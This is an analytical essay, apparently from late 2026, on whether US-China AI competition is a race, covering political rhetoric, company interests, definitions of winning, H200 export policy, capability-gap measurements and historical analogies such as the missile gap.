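In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI safety because, he told reporters, America was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order asking companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office. The article also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI.

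On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that America was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted some need for regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Amodei and Altman had both spent years telling Washington that it had to beat China, and Trump was now using that argument against their call to slow down.

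Trump told reporters in Ireland, "We can put guardrails", but he didn't say which rules he had in mind. Later that day he denied playing down the risks and said AI was "going to be more good than bad, but by a lot". House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some guardrails, provided that America didn't lose its "edge" over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for action to slow AI development. According to AsiaOne, neither Johnson nor Jeffries set out concrete steps for Congress to take.

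### How common race talk is

Researchers have counted race language in the press only up to 2020. CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for any description of AI as a competition, including phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. Most used the language to explain events. In the United States, the people who most often used it to push for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

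In *Contending Frames*, a paper for CSET, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger search. They found 125,567 articles from American news sources that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020, and used software to look for words such as "rivalry" or "arms race" within 20 characters of the mention. They recorded 1,702 cases, or about 1.4 per cent of the articles. The share again peaked in 2015 and then levelled out, but there were so many more articles about AI by 2020 that 728 of the cases came from that year.

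The software probably missed a lot. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) instead used people to read and label a sample of articles. In the part of the sample drawn from the same news database, they found competition language in 649 of 9,984 AI articles, or 6.5 per cent, nearly five times the share the software found. They also used a looser definition, which included, for example, a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook in a speech-processing contest.

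None of these studies isolates the race between the United States and China, because all three include rivalry between companies. In the larger search, 509 of the 1,702 cases, or 30 per cent, came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases rather than journalism. Some of those releases may have announced a competition for AI developers, since the software also searched for the word "competition".

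Race talk was a small part of AI coverage before ChatGPT, but it was already common among foreign-policy writers before 2017. The Chinese plan gave it a focus. It is harder to say how much race talk has grown since 2020. Moore's complaint suggests that it is now routine in Congress, but that is one member's impression.

### What the companies gained

Critics argue that technology companies spread the race story to get contracts, investment and lighter rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), writes that the idea of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's history, so his statement and that history shouldn't count as independent support. Axios similarly wrote in 2025 that the "beat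 China" message was coming largely from inside the industry.

Transformer reports the first four sums in the table below, and Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports the last.

| Sum | What it was | Connection to the China argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $10 billion | Palantir's defence contracts | Karp said America had to dominate AI before its adversaries did |
| $249 million | Scale AI's 2022 deal with the Pentagon | Wang warned Congress about Chinese spending |
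| Over $1.5 billion | Assets of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund | His essay predicts demand for the things the fund invests in |
| Over $100 million | Money raised by Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | It opposes policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority" |
| Over $105 million | Federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies in 2025 | Loose, since the total covers every subject they lobbied on |

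These sums show that the people making the argument had a lot to gain from it, but not that the argument won the contracts. Palantir and Scale AI sell products that the Pentagon might have bought anyway, and the $10 billion is a ceiling rather than an amount paid. The lobbying also extends well beyond AI developers. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, working for industries including health care and finance.

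Better evidence comes from what companies wrote when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to let developers train models on copyrighted work. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, studied all 10,068 responses, reading 45 themselves and using a language model to sort the full set by type of author and outlook. Companies stressed American leadership and national security, while civil society groups and members of the public were more concerned with safety, civil liberties and copyright. The sorting was rough, since two models agreed on an author's outlook only about 85 per cent of the time in a trial, but the researchers found the same divide in the responses they read.

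The journalist Robert Wright tried to test whether companies play up China to get favours. If they do, he reasoned, those that play it up most should also ask for the most. In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, Wright (2025) gave ChatGPT the submissions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked it to rank them on both measures. OpenAI came first in both rankings, but with only three companies, the same one would top both a third of the time by chance. Wright calls the test rough, and he thinks Amodei's hostility to China is more sincere than Altman's.

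### Why a speaker's interest doesn't settle the matter

Scale AI's contracts give it a financial interest in saying that China is close behind in AI. That interest doesn't show whether the claim is true, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

The companies' interests also differ. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found that the largest developers disagreed over how to thwart China. Anthropic wants strict chip controls. Nvidia, which loses sales to those controls, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and it recently got permission to sell AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Nearly all the companies talk about winning, but their views on how America should do it seem to match their business interests.

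The September 2026 appeal for slower development is also evidence against the idea that the race was only a sales pitch. Altman and Amodei had promoted the idea of a race for years, yet they asked for a slowdown that could cost both their companies money. They may have had commercial reasons for asking, such as keeping smaller rivals behind, but they would hardly have asked for restraint if they had cared only about avoiding it.

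Many other advocates had no company to promote. Sullivan and Matheny were public officials when they worked on the policy. Stephan Lang, a former career diplomat who dealt with technology policy in Asia, told Roll Call that leading in AI was "essential to our strategic national interests". Officials and politicians have their own interests, such as bigger budgets or votes, although this issue may win few votes. In a spring 2025 RAND survey that Roll Call cites, only 37 per cent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical".

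A speaker's interest should count for less when other people can check the claim. In 2017, Altman told intelligence officials about a secret Chinese AGI project while asking for billions of dollars. They couldn't easily verify the claim, and they were right to be suspicious. Wang and Sacks also had money or policies at stake when they said in 2025 that Chinese models were catching up, but anyone who doubted them could download R1 and try it.

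## What would count as winning

Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", but he didn't say what winning would involve. People who call AI a race mean at least four different things by winning it: reaching AGI or superintelligence first, having the world run on American technology, spreading AI through the economy fastest, and having the stronger AI-equipped military. Of these, only reaching AGI or superintelligence is much like crossing a finish line.

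### Reaching AGI or superintelligence first

Aschenbrenner holds the purest form of this view, in which the goal is superintelligence. Chhabra, the former Biden adviser at Anthropic, also expects a breakthrough soon. He told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that developers would build "powerful AI" during the current administration, which ends in January 2029 (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

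It would be hard to tell when anyone had built AGI, because there is no agreed test for it. A company could announce it early to impress investors or keep quiet to protect its lead. A more practical sign would be a lab whose research continued at full speed without its human researchers, but outsiders might not find out for months.

Coming second would be disastrous only if the winner quickly used its advantage to gain a permanent lead or to disarm its rival. Suppose a lab in each country reaches AGI, six months apart. If the faster country did neither of those things in that time, the delay would be expensive for the slower one, but both countries would end up with cheap, skilled mental labour.

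### Having the world run on American technology

David Sacks gave the most precise definition of winning in a speech in June 2025. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, he said that if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that means that we won". Krishnan similarly prefers to measure success by market share.

This is the easiest of the four to check, and the United States may already have passed 80 per cent when Sacks chose that number. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry who testified alongside Chhabra, cited median estimates in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China's capacity to make advanced chips in 2026 and 2027 would be less than 5 per cent of the West's. If chips that American companies design and TSMC makes count as American, most new compute is already American. Winning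 would then mean keeping that market share, which a country can lose the following year.

The definition also depends on which layer of the technology stack people count. If a Brazilian company runs a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips, that counts as an American success by Sacks's measure. Chhabra would disagree, because he wants other countries to use American models and applications as well as American chips.

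Second place in this contest is worth a lot. A country that supplied a fifth of the world's AI computing would have a very large industry, and its customers could keep using its products even if a rival's were more popular.

### Spreading AI through the economy fastest

Miller doubts that AI is heading for an AGI threshold, which he calls a "discontinuous leap". He expects AI to change the world through use in many industries over many years, so he thinks leadership requires strong AI companies and wide use of AI in every sector. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, takes a similar view. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he says the two countries need to "win the AI future", a contest with no clear end point.

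Researchers could compare how many companies use AI in each country, or how fast productivity grows, but they couldn't tell from either measure when the contest was over. Usage figures can also be misleading, since a company that drafts emails with a chatbot may count the same as one that has automated its warehouses.

The slower country would still get richer as its companies adopted AI. But Miller thinks the country that leads in deploying AI tools and infrastructure will gain political influence. He expects data centres to become a "chokepoint", something that other countries depend on and that its owner can cut off.

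Miller's endpoint leads to different priorities from Aschenbrenner's. He wants high schools, vocational programmes and community colleges to teach people to use AI in ordinary jobs, and he wants more skilled immigration. About 40 per cent of top AI researchers from China worked in the United States in 2023, and he warns that fewer are now coming.

### Having the stronger AI-equipped military

Chhabra told the senators that China would gain "transformative advantages" in national security if its AI matched or surpassed America's. Like Amodei, he thinks matching America would be enough because China has so much industry. He said China's manufacturing and defence industrial base was more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. Thiessen and Durns also care most about military strength.

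Governments can count ships and drones, but they can't be sure whose forces are stronger until they fight. Both sides might believe they are ahead, which would make war more likely. To protect itself, the weaker side only has to make an attack too damaging for the attacker, and nuclear weapons help it do that.

Chhabra's main example is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations and used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This is good evidence that AI is useful for spying, but weaker evidence that the country with the best models gets the advantage, because the hackers got the benefit of a leading model by using Claude Code, an American product made by Anthropic.

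### The bomb, the Moon and electricity

The atomic bomb is the best example of a technology race in which coming first mattered. The United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. Sam Roggeveen argues in the Lowy Institute commentary that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. But the American monopoly lasted only four years, and he is less sure that coming second, or even fourth, mattered much during the Cold War.

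Roggeveen concludes that AI is a race in the 1945 sense if AI will be a weapon more important than nuclear arms and the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival like the Second World War. The second condition doesn't hold at present, because the two countries compete hard but aren't fighting. A war over Taiwan could change that quickly, and a temporary lead might then matter a great deal.

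The race to the Moon had a clear finish. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, and the Soviet Union never landed anyone. The United States gained prestige and a lot of engineering experience, but the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another 22 years. Around the time of the landing, it was also catching up with the United States in long-range nuclear missiles, which mattered far more to the balance of power. Similarly, everyone might agree that the first lab to announce AGI had won, and rivals might still do the same thing a year later.

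Electricity had no single winner. London had a public power station in January 1882, several months before Thomas Edison opened one in New York, but by 1914 Britain's electrical industry had fallen behind those of the United States and Germany. Countries that adopted electricity later still got electric light and motors, and they could learn from earlier adopters' mistakes.

So far, AI has been most like electricity. Companies in both countries sell it, people in both countries use it, and each country soon matches the other's advances. The atomic bomb would be a better comparison if recursive self-improvement gave one country a military capability that the other couldn't copy in time.

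### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

Selling a chip to China can bring America closer to one kind of victory and further from another, so the choice of endpoint matters in practice. Suppose the world has 75 units of compute from American chips outside China and 25 units from Chinese chips inside it. Nvidia then sells China another 25 units. American chips now provide 100 of 125 units, or 80 per cent, which meets Sacks's target. But China's compute has doubled, and the rest of the world's advantage over it has shrunk from 3:1 to 3:2.

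Sacks wanted to win in both ways. MeriTalk reports that in the same speech he called for a "large compute differential" with China and said America didn't want its advanced chips going to adversaries. The administration has had trouble combining these aims since.

The Trump administration's first reversal was on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the US limits on sales to China. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. The next dispute was over the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but weaker than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

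Chhabra asked the Senate to keep the H200 out of China. He called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could help China close the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably made about 100 times as many of them. If AI kept improving at its current pace, he predicted, loosening the controls would look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization.

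Although Miller doubts that AGI is coming, he gave similar advice about chips. He warned that large-scale sales to China would undermine America's "commanding lead" in computing power. China has around 20 per cent of the world economy, and he thought having only 5 per cent of the world's AI compute would seriously hold it back. Widespread use of AI also requires chips, so withholding them can make sense even to someone who expects slow, steady progress.

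Miller also agreed with Trump officials that if China came close to catching up in chipmaking, it could win customers abroad by selling chips below market prices. But he saw little evidence that it was close. The argument for selling chips to win markets therefore also depends on Chinese companies soon making enough good chips to replace American ones.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, thought it was wrong to give up the Chinese market whatever the risk. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him saying in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country".

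Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) makes a more careful case for selling chips. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman had asked in Foreign Affairs whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau, and argued that if it accelerates, Washington should tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain. The Brookings commentary agrees that the answer should guide chip policy, but favours looser controls because, it argues, progress from scaling seems to have "hit a wall".

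That evidence is out of date. AI models improved rapidly during the rest of 2026, so the commentary's reasoning now gives more support to withholding chips. Its other arguments don't depend on a plateau. According to the commentary, a ban shuts American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leaves it to Chinese competitors. The commentary also cites GLM-5, a capable model that, like LongCat 2.0, relied entirely on Chinese chips.

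Trump had sided with the sellers in December 2025, the month of the Senate hearing, when he announced that he would allow H200 exports to approved customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions in its January 2026 rule. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and exports could not delay American orders. The rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

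Few chips were exported at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster, which suggests he was not the obstacle.

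The Chinese government was a bigger obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. These figures weaken the case for selling, because American companies can't win a market that Beijing won't fully open. They don't show that the chips are unimportant to China, whose companies clearly wanted them.

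Meanwhile, Washington was tightening its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe guidance from 31 May confirming that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. November's rule on rented computing power, which took effect on the 19th, went further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies when a data centre gives such companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly 570 chips of the most powerful type that the January rule lets officials consider for China.

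The November rule again combines two ideas of winning. Johnson quotes its aim of making it harder for Chinese companies to "train advanced SI models", which is what someone worried about AGI would want. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also promises to promote "global adoption of American technology". The rule accordingly formally repeals most of a Biden-era plan to license chip sales worldwide. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes doesn't include any change to the January policy on H200s.

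Nvidia had stopped shipping those chips by then. Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive the week before, announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that they are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the administration's licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions about the sales, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

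## How far ahead the United States is

The best American models are probably about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States also has between five and ten times as much computing power as China. Chinese companies charge less, and on at least one large marketplace developers use their models more than anyone else's.

### The lead in months

The gap is usually stated as the time since an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures it using an index that combines scores from many tests. From 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

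The US government does its own testing through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind the leading US models in April. DeepSeek's own published scores suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because the center committed to its tests in advance and included two with non-public questions, which a developer would have struggled to train on. In one of these, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

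Eight months is a big difference in ability because models are improving so fast. CAISI measures ability with a method from exam statistics. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times better odds. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times better. If DeepSeek's model could solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

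The gap then narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from December 2025, a gap of six months. At hacking, it matched a model from February, a gap of four months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar result, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at four months since January 2026. That comparison isn't strictly between countries, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

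In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some people concluded that the American lead had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking while costing 40 per cent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

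A week after the release, the British and American testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 of the 41 cases, on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 did finish the break-in once in ten attempts, which few models from any country had managed. These tests cover only hacking, so Kimi K3 could be closer to the American models in other areas.

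In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States was six to nine months ahead. This is an informed judgement rather than a new measurement, and labs have released newer models since the summer's tests.

### Why some measures show almost no gap

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual collection of AI data, said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. That figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily says the gap fell to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released another model in September.

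Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 97.4. These tests are saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, so the scores can't show how far apart the models are. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80. People could therefore cite the mathematics results to argue that China has caught up, or PortBench to argue for more export controls.

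The Stanford figure may also miss differences in how well the models handle long tasks. The 2025 edition of the index took its comparison from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2026 edition did the same, the 2.7 per cent gap is about 40 points on a rating of around 1,500, and the American model would win about 56 per cent of the votes. Voters can judge whether an answer is clear and helpful, but they would struggle to judge which model is better at a week of research.

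Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 tests for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that the list had no hacking tests and no serious mathematics. The blogger measured Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a lot of weight to office tasks and short programming problems, and at 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Both could be right, since a model can be nearly as useful for everyday work while being clearly worse at the hardest problems.

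The lag in months measures how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now, and China may need longer than that to catch up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match it 11 months later, in March 2027, although the fastest Chinese labs might do it in December 2026. The projection assumes that both countries stay on their recent trends, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact month.

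Unreleased models probably make the true American lead larger than the lead measured from public models. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 thinks that American labs test for safety more thoroughly, which might add another month. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the American and Chinese release delays should count.

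### Models trained on rivals' outputs

A lab that distils a rival's model gets some of the benefit of expensive research without doing it. The lab can train its own model on the rival model's answers and also use the rival model to grade its own model's work.

A distilled model can look closer to the frontier than it is. It learns most about whatever its developer thought to ask the stronger model, which is likely to include the skills that popular tests measure. A lab that relies on copying would also have trouble taking the lead, because it would then have no stronger model to copy. So a lab that is six months behind with a distilled model may need much more than six months to take the lead.

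It is hard to say how much of China's progress comes from this. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder argues that the poor hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the accusation. Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves less to copy. But this pattern doesn't hold for every Chinese model, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier at hacking than overall.

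scaling01 found that since about autumn 2025 the leading Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain that. So could the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead, or that the labs trained specifically for the skills in the index.

The best evidence is a recent delay at Z.ai. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing others from copying their models through distillation. This explanation comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

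The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese labs could do alone from what they get from America, including model answers to train on, smuggled chips and stolen secrets. If they depend heavily on America, slower progress in the United States would slow China too, and the gap would shrink less than people expect.

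### Chips, money and people

America's lead is much larger in the inputs to AI than in the models themselves. For computing power, the table uses Segal's figures for installed machines and a Council on Foreign Relations estimate of output by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The private investment figures come from Stanford's 2025 index, and the largest companies' spending plans from Brookings. MacroPolo, a think tank, looked at where researchers with papers at a top AI conference worked. The software company SAS commissioned the survey of business leaders.

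| Measure | United States | China | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of world GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | Segal |
| Computing power of AI chips produced in 2026 | Nvidia: 100 | Huawei: 4 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion | Stanford |
| Planned spending by large companies | $650 billion in 2026 (four companies) | $53 billion over three years (Alibaba) | Brookings |
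| Where top AI researchers worked, 2022 | 42% | 28% | MacroPolo |
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 | 65% | 83% | SAS |
| Organisations that had fully implemented it, 2024 | 24% | 19% | SAS |

The estimate for Huawei is generous. It assumes 800,000 chips in 2025, which was double the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. Even on these assumptions, Huawei's output falls to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027. China's share of installed computing power is higher than that because Chinese companies also own a lot of Nvidia hardware and Huawei isn't the only Chinese chipmaker. More recent estimates of the overall ratio vary. Wang says the United States has about seven times China's computing power and that the gap is widening, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a ratio of ten.

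RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on any one training run than on a country's whole AI industry, which would explain why American and Chinese models are only months apart. A lab can concentrate its chips on one big model and leave less for everything else, and it may not need very many. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025 scored 147, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, scored 145. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute to train, although it calls the Grok figure speculative. A chip shortage should hurt more when a country wants to run millions of copies of a model or try thousands of research ideas at once.

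The private investment figures leave out Chinese state funds, and the spending row compares four American companies with one Chinese company. But Brookings says Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, while Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year.

The gap in researchers is the smallest of these and has been closing. MacroPolo's figures for 2019 were 59 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in China. Wang thinks that China now has more AI researchers in total, but that many of the best still move to America for the pay, the colleagues and the chips.

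In the two SAS rows, which cover adoption, more Chinese organisations had tried generative AI, but more American ones had finished putting it into use. The survey is two years old and relies on managers describing their own companies, so it can't show who is ahead now.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, in the 30 days to 7 October 2026, handling about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), according to China Daily. Another Chinese model, GLM 5.3 Flash, came third with 55 trillion. Big companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these figures overstate China's share of the whole market. Low prices probably explain much of the use. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. A company that needs to sort a million customer emails may care more about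 price than about which country has the best model.

### What would change the gap

Current American policy tends to widen the gap. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power under the November rule. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until 2027 for the same reason.

The gap could narrow if Beijing let in the H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, if Chinese labs found new ways around the distillation safeguards, or if American labs slowed down while Chinese labs didn't. Better Chinese chips would help more in the long run, but Wang expects them to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

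### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Americans have badly overestimated a rival's progress before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and two months later it launched Sputnik. A year after the test, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet missiles by 1961 against 70 American ones.

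These were estimates of what Soviet factories could build, and nobody knew what they were actually building. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

An American spy satellite first returned film in August 1960. In September 1961, after more satellite pictures came in, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational ICBMs. The United States already had several dozen, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

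Several people and institutions benefited from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign and won narrowly. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Missile manufacturers got more orders, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the gap had turned out not to exist. Khrushchev also benefited for a while because other governments overestimated his strength.

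The missile gap is a poor comparison for Chinese open-weight models, because outsiders can test them. It better fits claims about secret projects, such as Altman's 2017 claim, or about what China could build if it put all its resources into AI.

### The Soviet bomb, 1949

It is just as possible to underestimate a rival's progress. In the late 1940s the CIA thought the Soviet Union might have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. A CIA memo dated 20 September still gave the same dates.

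American analysts had relied heavily on the belief that the Soviets were short of uranium. The Soviets found more than expected, including in East Germany. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, also gave them its design.

Chips have a similar role in today's estimates. China's shortage of them is the main reason to expect it to stay behind, and distillation and theft could again make up for part of it. A forecast based only on chip counts would miss any gains China has made that way, which the seven-month average already includes.

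## Whether China is running the same race

The second premise of the sole-superpower argument is that China is in the race and could win it. Chinese labs are close enough to American ones that a Chinese lab might take the lead. That doesn't establish that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that the government isn't trying to.

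Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the American picture of China, not to the theory behind the race. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which he accepts that AI might at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. To test his objection, we need to distinguish between what the Chinese government orders, what Chinese companies want and what Chinese scholars write.

### What the government has told officials to do

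China's most comprehensive public plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. In its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the State Council (2025) told ministries and provinces to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It wants adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Many of the instructions are practical, covering crop breeding, care for the elderly and bidding for public contracts. Transformer points out that the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

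Officials have since written more detailed plans of the same kind. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which CSET translated, proposes selecting 1,000 companies as benchmarks for the rest of industry.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer, but this commits it to very little. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the phrase may refer to a versatile system rather than one that matches skilled humans.

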